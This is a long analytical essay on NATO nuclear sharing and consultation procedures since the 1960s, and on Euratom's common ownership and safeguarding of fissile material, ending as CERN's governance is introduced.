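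The word "whatsoever" covered groups of states as well as single ones. A fleet that took ownership of American warheads would have been a recipient, so the treaty ruled out the Multilateral Force as the Americans had designed it. In return, the Soviets accepted a text that did not mention consultation, joint planning or American bombs on allied bases. American officials told their allies in 1967 that the treaty did not forbid what it did not mention, but other governments still dispute that interpretation.

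A narrower version of the European clause survived in the same explanation. A single federal European state could inherit the weapons of Britain or France if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. An alliance or a joint committee would not qualify.

### A seat at the table

McNamara had meanwhile started a different approach. At a meeting of NATO defence ministers in Paris on 31 May and 1 June 1965, he proposed a small committee to bring the allies into nuclear planning. The committee first met that November and set up working groups. The State Department's *Introduction* to its records for these years says that NATO established two permanent bodies in December 1966, a Nuclear Defense Affairs Committee and the Nuclear Planning Group. The smaller Planning Group did most of the work. It began with seven members, four of which (the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy) had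 permanent seats.

Diplomats called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a fleet. Unlike the fleet, it addressed how little the allies knew about the weapons that were supposed to defend them. In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, the head of the West German armed forces, believed NATO's commander could release nuclear warheads only with the unanimous approval of the allies. His minister, Strauss, said the American president's authority would be enough, but admitted that NATO had deliberately left the question vague. *A nuclear education* argues that American officials gradually came to see this ignorance as a cause of the alliance's quarrels.

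Healey had made much the same point in December 1964. He thought the most important benefit of any joint force would be educational, and that allies did not learn nuclear strategy just by having missiles nearby. If he was right, NATO could get the main benefit without building any ships.

Information was also much easier to share than ownership. The United States could tell seven governments about its plans without giving any of them a veto, but each new owner of the fleet would have made the voting harder. A committee needed little money and no new treaty that the Senate could reject. It gave West Germany no new weapons, so the Soviet Union had less reason to object. A disappointed government could also leave without a dispute over property.

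But the allies accepted the committee partly because they had no alternatives left. In December 1965 Erhard was still asking Johnson for a share in "hardware". France withdrew from NATO's integrated command in 1966, Britain did not want the fleet, and Erhard's government fell a few weeks before the Planning Group began. West Germany also kept its dual-key weapons, so its forces still had a physical role in nuclear defence. It might have been less satisfied with information and a seat on the committee if it had lost those weapons too.

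The Germans kept pressing for a say before anyone used nuclear weapons. In March 1968 Johnson approved arrangements for consulting them, which the State Department expected to satisfy their request for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field". The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature that July, and West Germany signed it in November 1969.

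## NATO nuclear sharing since 1968

The Nuclear Planning Group gave NATO's members a part in planning for nuclear war, but the members expected other bodies to handle any decision to use the weapons. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each ally answer an armed attack with "such action as it deems necessary", so it does not oblige an ally with nuclear weapons to consult the others before using them. Consultation therefore rests on later political promises, most of which are qualified.

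### How a request would travel

Jeffrey Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, reconstructed the Cold War procedure from declassified papers. By the early 1980s it ran roughly as follows:

1. A front-line commander who could not hold his position would ask for nuclear weapons, and the request would go up to the Supreme Allied Commander.
2. The Supreme Allied Commander would send an early notification, then a warning (a "Whiskey" message), then the request itself (a "Romeo" message). These would go to NATO headquarters, every member's defence ministry and the two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain.
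3. Governments would instruct their ambassadors, who would discuss the request in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, or in the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. The secretary general would pass their views to the nuclear powers.
4. The American president would decide on American weapons and the British prime minister on British ones. They would tell the commander and the allies what they had decided.
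5. For an American bomb on an allied base, the release order and the unlocking code would go to the American unit guarding it, which would hand the bomb to the host's air force.
6. The host's government would let its pilots take off.

The third step was the least certain. American officials noted in 1969 that the Supreme Allied Commander, who is always an American, could sound out Washington informally before the allies knew he was considering using nuclear weapons. They thought the United States did not have to consult NATO even about a formal request until it had tentatively decided to grant it.

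The current procedure is secret, but NATO has published a summary that requires more approval than the Cold War rules did. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Jacklyn Majnemer, 2025) quotes a 2022 NATO factsheet, under which a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation by the US president and the British prime minister. Since the group decides by consensus, this appears to give a veto to every NATO member except France, which does not belong to the group. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the allies could all agree unless one of them had already been attacked with nuclear weapons. They also cannot see why releasing an American bomb should require the British prime minister's authorisation.

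### Where an ally can refuse

An ally that hosts no bombs can argue against their use but can do little to prevent it. Several such allies have agreed to support a nuclear strike with ordinary aircraft, for example by refuelling the bombers or attacking air defences. They could withdraw that help, but Majnemer points out that the United States could use its own aircraft instead.

*Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture* (Andreasen, Williams and colleagues, 2018) confirms that a host country whose pilots would fly the nuclear mission can still keep them on the ground. To stop the Americans from collecting the bombs, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American troops on its own base.

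Turkey may be in a stronger position than its lack of a current flying role suggests. It does not let the United States permanently keep combat aircraft at Incirlik, the base in southern Turkey where the bombs are stored. American crews would have to fly in before they could use the bombs, and Turkey could refuse them permission to land. By contrast, American aircraft are already based at Aviano.

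Some hosts also have written promises, such as Italy's 1962 consent agreement. Canada's 1963 agreement required both governments to authorise use, but a further exchange of notes in 1965 let the commander of North American air defence bypass Ottawa in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on North America or on another ally. Canada therefore lost its veto in the cases where someone was most likely to want to use the weapons. Under a 1971 arrangement, Britain had to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need his agreement.

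In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most affected by a proposed strike: those that supplied the warhead or the means of delivery, and those whose territory the weapon would be launched from or used on. This gave West Germany more say in discussions than Portugal or Iceland, but no veto over a strike.

### "Time and circumstances permitting"

NATO first wrote down its promise to consult at a meeting in Athens in May 1962. The Athens Guidelines made the promise weaker as the attack became more serious:

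| Soviet action | What the allies could expect |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | "Extremely limited" opportunities to consult |
| Large conventional attack | Consultation "anticipated" |
| Smaller attack that conventional forces could not stop | Consultation in the Council before use |

Officials summarised this as consultation "time and circumstances permitting". The qualification was reasonable for a nuclear attack, because missiles might arrive before the ambassadors could meet, but it also let a president decide whether there was time. The guidelines contained no procedure, and two months later General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that nobody had officially defined how the Council would reach a decision. In 1966 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Supreme Allied Commander, said that when he received requests to release weapons during an exercise, he put them on the secretary general's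 desk.

The question became more pressing after NATO adopted flexible response in 1967. Under this strategy, the alliance would first try to stop an attack with conventional forces. If that failed, it would use a small number of nuclear weapons before turning to general nuclear war. A limited first strike would leave more time to consult than an all-out response to a surprise attack, and would probably fall on or near allied territory. The Provisional Political Guidelines of 1969 set out what ministers should consider before such a strike, and treated it mainly as a way to show the Soviet Union that NATO was resolved to go on. NATO amended the guidelines in 1986.

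The allies had also tried to settle the procedure for consultation. In the summer of 1968 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, had his staff send governments a questionnaire asking who could start one, who would make the final decision and whether the allies should aim for a common view. The United States chose not to answer. Canada and Britain suggested that the Council or the Defence Planning Committee should have a veto even after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying one committee or its communications.

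Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, told Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures might paralyse the decision-maker, meaning the United States. Little had changed by May 1974, when Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told a meeting that consultation did not have "as an objective the development of a collective view".

Michaels concludes that NATO kept the process vague on purpose. A clear rule would either have given the allies a veto, which the United States thought would weaken deterrence, or have made it plain that they had none, which would have divided the alliance. The unanswered questionnaire is strong evidence that the Americans were deliberately vague. Some Europeans also had reasons to avoid clarity. In the 1950s Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons, they would press the government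 to oppose it. West German officials wanted a say, but they also feared that long consultations would let the fighting spread through Germany before NATO acted.

War on the Rocks takes a more favourable view of consultation. Citing declassified files, it argues that work on the 1969 guidelines did much to reassure the non-nuclear allies. The two accounts are compatible, because allies could discuss for years what a sensible first strike would look like, and gain some influence over American planning, without settling who would make the final decision to launch one.

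The allies' trust in this arrangement depended partly on what the United States did outside it. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold "urgent consultations" whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. The United States had discussed the text with Britain but not with all its other allies. Some of them complained that the Americans had promised to consult the Soviet Union before consulting them.

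### What the exercises showed

NATO rehearsed the procedure in large exercises called WINTEX. In WINTEX-75, NATO's two main commanders sent warnings and requests to the Defence Planning Committee. The committee took military advice, discussed each message and sent its views to the nuclear powers through the secretary general. Meanwhile, a mock Cabinet in London instructed the British ambassador. American officials worried about how long the messages took to reach the committee and the capitals. The warnings existed partly to make up for this delay, by letting governments start thinking before a commander made a request.

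The exercises probably made the decision look easier than it would have been. West Germany's ambassador complained after WINTEX-75 that only his country had sent senior people. An American review of WINTEX-77 found that players tended to skip the "weighty decisions" of getting fifteen nations to go to war together. A participant in a 1968 exercise said that staff officers worked on making their requests sound desperate enough for political leaders to approve. This was a worrying habit to practise, because the allies being consulted would have relied on the same messages to know how the battle was going.

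Consultation could also have been dangerous, because the Soviet Union might have learned from it that a strike was coming and struck first. In early 1983 the KGB told some of its station chiefs to look for signs of a NATO nuclear attack, and its instructions described the consultation procedure fairly accurately.

NATO practised for nuclear war much less after the Cold War. Andreasen and colleagues reported in 2018 that its ambassadors had apparently not met formally as the Nuclear Planning Group for fifteen years. Crisis exercises at headquarters had stopped short of releasing a weapon, because officials thought practising that step would scare the public. Allied aircraft needed at least thirty days to prepare for a nuclear mission, compared with fifteen minutes for the German fighter-bombers of 1962.

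### Greece and Turkey in 1974

The Cold War arrangements were based on the assumption that the host and the United States would face a common enemy. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear bombs on alert aircraft, came close to a general war with each other. Greek and Turkish soldiers guarded the outside of the bases, and there were few Americans inside.

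American custodians took the bombs off the alert aircraft and put them into storage. Separating the bombs from the aircraft was the main protection, since some American weapons there still had no coded locks. The hosts had little reason to resist, because their aircraft could still fight in Cyprus without the bombs. They also had good reason not to seize a bomb, since using one would have turned the United States against them. The episode shows that custodians could regain control when a host let them, but it is poor evidence about what would have happened if Greece or Turkey had refused.

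Greece then left NATO's integrated military command and did not return until 1980. American bombs stayed in the country until 2001, so the custody arrangement outlasted Greece's absence from the command that the arrangement was meant to serve.

### Incirlik in July 2016

In July 2016, analysts thought that about fifty American nuclear bombs were at Incirlik air base in Turkey. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighters. The government then closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity, and the Americans there relied on generators for about a week. Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander.

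The bombs were much harder to reach than those of 1974. American forces guarded them in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, and none were loaded on aircraft. The United States had put a new security fence around 21 of the shelters the year before. Anyone who got into a vault would still have had to defeat the coded lock on the bomb. There is no public evidence that the plotters or the government tried to take the bombs, so the vaults and locks were apparently never tested.

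These defences were better suited to a brief mutiny than to a hostile host government. Turkey controlled the power supply, the roads and the airspace, so it could have kept the bombs from leaving indefinitely. In 2019, when relations had worsened again, the *New York Times* reported that American officials were reviewing plans to remove them. Kristensen and colleagues found strong hints that the bombs were still there in July 2023. Removing them would have ended the risk of losing them, but it would also have signalled to Turkey and everyone else that the United States no longer trusted an ally.

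### Bombs and aircraft in 2026

The number of US nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at more than 7,000 in 1971. After the Cold War, the United States withdrew all but about 700 air-dropped bombs, then cut those to 480 by 2000 and about 180 by 2007. The 2023 figures below are estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, because governments do not publish the actual numbers.

| Base | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Who would deliver them | Aircraft there in mid-2026 |
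|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgium | F-16 |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | Germany | Tornado |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italy | Tornado |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Netherlands | F-35A |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | United States | F-16 |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | United States | None permanently |
| Lakenheath, Britain | None counted | United States | F-15E and F-35A |

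The information on aircraft in the last column comes mostly from William Alberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*. Alberque, a former director of arms control at NATO, treats Lakenheath as an active nuclear base and dates the bombs' arrival to July 2023. That date is doubtful, because Kristensen and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that the United States was still preparing the base. Other analysts think the bombs arrived in July 2025, when an American transport aircraft flew to Lakenheath from a nuclear storage base in New Mexico. Neither government has confirmed that the bombs are in Britain.

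In January 2025 the head of the American agency that builds nuclear weapons said that deployment abroad of the newest bomb, the B61-12, was complete. The bomb has a guided tail that makes it more accurate, but the older aircraft can carry it only as an unguided bomb. The added accuracy therefore depends on the F-35A, a stealth fighter that Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are buying. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system.

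NATO has also become more open about its nuclear exercises. Dawn's *Nato showcases nuclear drill amid Russian tensions* (2025) describes journalists at Volkel watching Steadfast Noon, the annual nuclear exercise. It involved more than 70 aircraft from 14 countries and no live nuclear bombs. According to Arms Control Today's *NATO, Russia Conduct Nuclear Exercises Amid Rising Tensions*, Finland and Sweden took part for the first time.

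Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy twelve F-35As and rejoin NATO's nuclear air mission. The aircraft will be based at Marham in Norfolk and would presumably collect American bombs from Lakenheath, so unlike Britain's Trident submarines, they could not carry out a nuclear strike unless the United States released the bombs.

### The review of 2026 and the French offer

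On 2 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing with its allies whether to put nuclear weapons in more European countries, partly to reassure them about possible cuts in American conventional forces. A person familiar with the talks told the paper that an agreement was not imminent. Alberque thinks new storage sites are unlikely for now. A new host would need a nuclear cooperation agreement, which goes to Congress, and another agreement on storage and custody. Storing weapons in Poland, which asked in 2023 for a larger part in nuclear sharing, would also raise the problem of NATO's 1997 statement to Russia that it had no intention of storing nuclear weapons in its newer member states. Some analysts think that statement has not applied since Russia annexed Crimea.

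Alberque expects NATO to certify more allied F-35As for the mission instead. If every ally took part, he estimates, NATO could eventually have 600 to 650 such aircraft. He also wants NATO to spread them over many more airfields in a crisis, because Russia could now destroy all the bombs and nuclear aircraft by hitting seven bases. With more air forces certified, a single host's refusal to fly would matter less, although the host could still try to stop the bombs from leaving its territory.

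Majnemer expects disagreements over control to become more important. The current host countries are some distance from Russia's border and may worry more than Poland or Estonia would about being drawn into a nuclear war. In a survey she cites, most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. President Trump's hostility towards allies also gives them more reason to fear that he would not defend them, or that he would act without consulting them.

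France has offered an alternative. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron proposed a debate on using French nuclear weapons to protect other European countries, but insisted that the French president would always decide whether to fire them. That July, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. By June 2026 Alberque was writing about France's success in making new nuclear arrangements across Europe, with some envy on NATO's behalf.

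The French offer gives allies even less control than American sharing does, because no ally would deliver a French weapon. It appeals to allies because a French president has more at stake in a European war than an American president does. France has been reluctant to accept limits before. West Germany took more than a decade to get France to promise to consult it about French missiles that would probably have landed on German soil. François Mitterrand made the promise in 1986, and the two governments had still not worked out how to carry it out when the Cold War ended.

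### Russian weapons in Belarus

Russia began a similar arrangement with Belarus during its war against Ukraine. Belarus removed a ban on nuclear weapons from its constitution in February 2022. Russia supplied Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and trained Belarusian crews and pilots. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived.

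In November 2023, Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that Russian nuclear warheads were in Belarus, although satellite pictures showed a new double fence at an old weapons depot near Asipovichy. A storage site would also need housing for the Russian unit that guards nuclear weapons, and Russia usually takes years to upgrade such sites. Training the Belarusian pilots seems to have taken about two weeks, while certifying a NATO aircraft and crew can take months or years. In December 2025, Russia said that its Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, had gone on duty in Belarus.

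Custody is probably simpler in Belarus than in NATO. Russian troops would guard the warheads, and Russia has no committee of allies to consult. Lukashenko could perhaps refuse to let Belarusian crews fire, but Russia has its own launchers and troops in the country.

### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

NATO argues that in peacetime, sharing does not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them, because Americans guard the bombs and hold the codes. American and Soviet negotiators also worded the ban to allow the existing arrangements, after the United States promised to keep its veto over its own weapons.

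Critics reply that the other parties signed the treaty's text, not a private understanding between its drafters. Many non-aligned states have argued at the treaty's review conferences that Belgian or German pilots who train to drop nuclear bombs are preparing to receive control of them, and that the treaty forbids transferring control "directly, or indirectly". Russia has made similar accusations for more than a decade.

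NATO has the better case that nuclear sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in peacetime. Training allied pilots does not transfer weapons to them, and coded locks make the American claim to control much more believable than it was in 1960. NATO's case is weaker for war, when an American unit would hand a nuclear weapon to a state that has promised never to receive one. The United States said in the 1960s that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" once a decision was made to go to war. The treaty's text has no such exception, and a state that wants to withdraw must give three months' notice. American officials showed their interpretation to the Soviet Union beforehand and to the Senate in 1968, but other governments never formally accepted it.

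In 2023, Putin defended the deployment in Belarus by saying that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades, and that Russia would do so "without violating our obligations". If the Belarus deployment complies with the treaty, it is hard to see how Russia can still accuse NATO of breaking it.

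## Euratom and common ownership of fissile material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from sharing ownership of its nuclear weapons with its allies, but states may own civil nuclear material in common. Since 1958 Euratom has owned almost all the enriched uranium and plutonium in its European members' civil nuclear industries.

### The plan of 1946

The United States had earlier proposed a much more ambitious plan. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how nations could control atomic energy together. David Lilienthal chaired the committee's five consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international agency that would own or lease the world's uranium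 and thorium and run the most dangerous plants itself.

Historians usually call this document *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same mines and plants serve peaceful and military purposes. If the agency alone could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its owner's intentions. The plan relied on uranium being indispensable, and the report concedes that control would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

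Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, while the Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviets had good reason to object, since they would have had to open their territory while the United States still had the only bombs, but the Americans also had good reason not to disarm in return for a promise.

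In December 1946, the UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* endorsed the technical premise that nuclear fuel could come only from uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained on the report, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have blocked the plan.

### Owner and holder

Euratom's six founders signed its treaty in Rome in March 1957. Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes only "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of Euratom. National law governs the ownership of everything else, including mines, uranium ore, reactors and factories.

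Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health. This made common ownership easier for private industry to accept. American law at the time also let only the government own fissile material, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

Euratom's ownership has almost no financial effect. When a company imports enriched uranium, it is credited with the uranium's value in a special account and charged the same amount because it keeps the material, so Euratom pays nothing. Under Article 89, any later gain or loss in value falls to the holder, not to Euratom.

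Euratom's practical powers come from other parts of the treaty. Article 52 set up a Supply Agency with first option on nuclear material produced in the Community and the sole right to conclude contracts for its supply. Article 57 requires producers to offer their material to the Agency before they use, move or store it. If the Agency exercises its option on ore, it becomes the owner. Its option on fissile material covers only the right to use the material, because Euratom already owns it. The Agency must treat users equally and meet every order unless there is a legal or material obstacle. The European Commission, which runs Euratom, supervises the Agency and can veto its decisions.

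The Commission is also responsible for safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted material from its declared use. Under Article 81, its inspectors have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards.

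Article 83 lists four sanctions against companies, in order of severity:

1. A warning.
2. Loss of special benefits, such as financial help.
3. Up to four months under outside administrators.
4. Withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

Under these safeguards, the Commission checks only that users do what they declared with nuclear material, not that the use is peaceful. Article 84 also exempts material intended for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose or has been placed in a military establishment. Euratom owns only material under safeguards, so this exemption also excludes the plutonium in French warheads from common ownership. The 1946 plan aimed to stop states from making bombs, whereas Euratom's founders left France free to build one.

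### One shipment from contract to reactor

In April 1990 Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American company in Richland, Washington, applied to send 62 tonnes of enriched uranium to its German subsidiary in Lingen. Like typical reactor fuel, the uranium was about 4.2% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Euratom Supply Agency certified in a letter to the US Department of Energy, *Application for an export license introduced by Advanced Nuclear Fuels Corporation*, that the subsidiary was "authorized by Euratom to receive and possess" the uranium.

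Suppose this uranium was for a German power station. The electricity company would negotiate with a supplier, and the Agency would then sign the contract. Under the treaty, the Agency is supposed to collect orders and offers and match them, but since 1960 the Agency has generally let users find their own suppliers. The uranium would become Euratom's property when the company imported it. The Lingen plant would record every batch, make it into fuel and send the fuel to the power station, which would keep similar records.

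| Stage | Who owns the material | Who holds it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before export | American supplier | American supplier | American regulators |
| Fuel plant | Euratom | Advanced Nuclear Fuels | Euratom and international inspectors |
| Reactor | Euratom | Electricity company | Euratom and international inspectors |
| Spent fuel, including new plutonium | Euratom | Electricity company | Euratom and international inspectors |

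Foreign uranium that comes to Europe only for processing and then leaves stays the property of its foreign owner. In 2006 the European Court of Justice confirmed that enrichment counts as processing for this purpose.

### The pallet at Lingen

Two weeks after the export application, workers at Lingen lost track of uranium they already had. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), on 8 May they took one box of uranium pellets from a pallet of four, then left the pallet outside beside some empty containers and forgot about it. The other three boxes held about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium.

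Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland. He saw radioactivity labels on the forgotten containers but assumed they were empty because of where they stood, so he replaced the labels with ones for empty containers. An ordinary lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. Staff at Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and Lingen informed the Commission the next day.

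The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. The plant's annual stocktaking showed a difference of only about 0.1% between the records and the material in store. But the company had exported enriched uranium without giving notice or recording it, and it had no second check that would have caught the mistake. The Commission thought a warning too mild and imposed the third of the four sanctions, placing the company under administration for four months.

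The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but only on matters connected with safeguards. The treaty required the Commission to choose them with Germany's agreement, which the German government gave by letter on 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990). The company appealed, and the European Court of Justice dismissed the case in January 1993. An appeal suspends this kind of sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement, so a company may be able to delay it for a long time by appealing.

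The Lingen case shows that Euratom can do more than write to a company that breaks the rules, but it is weak evidence that ownership matters. The Commission relied only on its safeguards powers, and its decision does not discuss who owned the uranium. A regulator that did not own the uranium could have imposed the same penalty. Euratom also depended on the holder for information, since its inspectors did not discover the loss.

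In 1992 the Commission brought another case under Article 83, against the nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland, where inspectors had found unrecorded transfers of material.

### France, the Agency and the Court

France resisted the Supply Agency for much of the 1960s. It was building its own nuclear arsenal and did not want a European body between its atomic energy commission and its suppliers. Article 76 of the treaty required the Council, where the member governments vote, to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. The Council did neither, so France maintained that the old rules had lapsed, and French buyers made contracts without the Agency.

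The Commission took France to the European Court of Justice, which ruled against France in 1971, holding that the old rules remained in force until the Council replaced them. The members still could not agree on new rules. The Agency went on approving contracts that users had negotiated themselves, and it hardly ever used its option.

In 1978, in response to a question from Belgium, the Court held that member states could not join an international convention on the physical protection of nuclear material without Euratom, partly because the material belonged to the Community. Ownership thus helped Euratom win a place in negotiations with other countries, though it gave Euratom little control over what companies did with the material.

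The Agency's signature could matter much more than Euratom's title to the uranium, which does not by itself stop anyone from using it. Without the signature, a buyer has no valid contract. In the 1990s the Agency would not approve a German electricity company's contract if the uranium came from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that source. The company sued, and the European courts upheld the Agency's decision in 1997 and again in 1999.

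Euratom's ownership of fissile material is largely a legal formality. The control that ownership was supposed to provide comes mainly from the powers to inspect, punish companies and refuse contracts. Even the most severe sanction, withdrawing a company's uranium, would require the cooperation of the country where the uranium was.

### Who inspects Europe

During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom amounted to Western Europe inspecting itself. It wanted countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites around the world. Euratom's members replied that they already had inspectors with strong legal powers. West Germany also disliked having to admit foreign inspectors to its plants when France, as a nuclear power, could refuse them.

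Euratom and the IAEA compromised in an agreement of April 1973 (INFCIRC/193). Euratom would keep its own accounts and do its own inspections. The IAEA would verify Euratom's findings, partly by sending inspectors to the same sites, and reach its own conclusions. The agreement took effect in 1977. At first the two bodies often duplicated each other's work, so in 1992 they agreed to share equipment and divide up the tasks.

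The charge of self-inspection was partly fair. An Italian inspector working for the Commission has little reason to hide missing German plutonium, so Euratom is more independent than a national inspectorate. But its member states are close political partners, and they might all prefer to handle an embarrassing case quietly. Two keyholders who answer to one commander pose the same problem. The IAEA adds inspectors from outside the Commission, but the Commission, unlike the IAEA, can take action directly against a company.

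### Britain leaves

Britain joined Euratom in 1973. In 2017 it gave notice that it would leave both the European Union and Euratom, as *BREXATOM* (2019) describes. By then it had about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest stockpile in the world. Some of it belonged in practice to foreign customers who had sent their spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing.

The European Union's *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* ended Euratom's ownership of fissile material in Britain when the transition period finished on 31 December 2020. Full title passed to the people and companies that already had the unlimited right to use the material, so nobody had to move any plutonium. Britain also took over Euratom's inspection equipment in the country and agreed to pay book value for it.

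Euratom gave up its title to material that companies in the remaining member states held in Britain, but kept nearly all the legal powers that had come with it. A German company with plutonium in Britain, for instance, became its owner. Euratom could still require the company to deposit the plutonium in a supervised store, conclude contracts for its supply and use any other right that ownership would have given Euratom.

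Britain had to replace Euratom's inspections as well as the common ownership of fissile material. It promised a national inspection system as effective as Euratom's. Its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force at 11 p.m. on the day the transition ended, according to the Council of the EU.

Britain's exit was orderly partly because Euratom did not try to keep the material. It would have had little chance of succeeding, since the plutonium was on British soil and Britain, a nuclear power, could guard it. The planners of NATO's missile fleet had wanted a country that left in the first fifteen years to forfeit its share of the property. Euratom's treaty had no such penalty, and a member could leave with everything it held.

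### New rules and Russian uranium

In July 2025, a new safeguards regulation replaced the 2005 one. The European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation* (2025) cites an evaluation that found the old rules had become less effective as technology changed. Operators must now consider safeguards earlier, when they plan and design a plant. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves revision of Euratom safeguarding regulation* adds that reporting requirements now depend more on the material's strategic value, so holders of small quantities have less paperwork. Some of the annexes do not apply until October 2028, according to VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator.

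Supply has caused more disagreement than safeguards since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits electricity companies with significant progress in finding non-Russian suppliers. But deliveries of Russian enrichment rose by almost 12% in 2025, according to Agency figures published by S&P Global. Russia's market share fell from 23.6% to 22.6% only because deliveries from plants in the EU grew faster.

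The Lingen plant is part of this dispute too. Its owner is now a subsidiary of the French company Framatome, and in July 2026 the state of Lower Saxony allowed the plant to make fuel for Soviet-designed reactors under licence from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. World Nuclear News' *Approval for VVER fuel production in Germany* (2026) counts nineteen such reactors in the EU. Rosatom's employees may enter the plant only in exceptional cases and under the regulator's supervision, and two people must check for tampering in every finished fuel rod that arrives from Russia.

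Framatome calls the licence a temporary step while it develops its own design, which will take several more years. The environmental group BUND has sued to stop the project (Digges, 2026, *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge*). It fears that Russian machinery in the plant could make sabotage or espionage easier. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert whom Digges quotes, thinks the arrangement still leaves Europe dependent on Russia, only in a less obvious way. Both concerns are reasonable, but Framatome already has orders it cannot fill on time without Rosatom, and refusing the licence might have led some customers to buy directly from Russia for longer.

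Christian Meyer, Lower Saxony's environment minister, opposed the project but said German law gave him no grounds to reject it. He wanted the EU to impose sanctions on Russian nuclear fuel, but too few member governments supported them. Euratom's ownership did not help him, because it begins only once the uranium is in Europe and leaves the holder free to use it.

The Supply Agency could do more, since it can refuse to sign contracts. The trade report *EU Russian uranium phase-out begins* (Metalnomist, July 2025) said that the Commission would stop the Agency from signing new Russian contracts in August. That seems to have been premature, because in January 2026 a Commission spokeswoman said a ban on Russian nuclear products was still in preparation and gave no date, according to UNN's *EU prepares ban on Russian nuclear products*. The treaty lets the Commission issue directives to the Agency,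 so the Commission might be able to restrict new contracts without waiting for sanctions. Buyers would probably challenge this in court, because the Agency must normally meet their orders, but the rulings of the 1990s suggest that the Agency could defend at least some limits on Russian supply.

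## CERN and ITER

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, owns and runs its machines with money from its member states, whereas Euratom owns nuclear material that companies hold and use. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* starts with a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in Lausanne in 1949. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, passed a resolution on the idea of a shared laboratory at Florence in 1950. European governments formed a planning council in February 1952 and opened a founding treaty for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953.

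### One state, one vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the organisation from any "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The members left this rule unchanged when they amended the Convention in 1971, as a comparison with the original text in the British foreign ministry's treaty collection (FCDO, 1960) confirms.

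The Council governs CERN, and each member state has one vote in it regardless of how much it contributes. Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years, and the Council revises the scale every three years. It can cap any member's share and charge poorer members less. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Estonia well under 1%.

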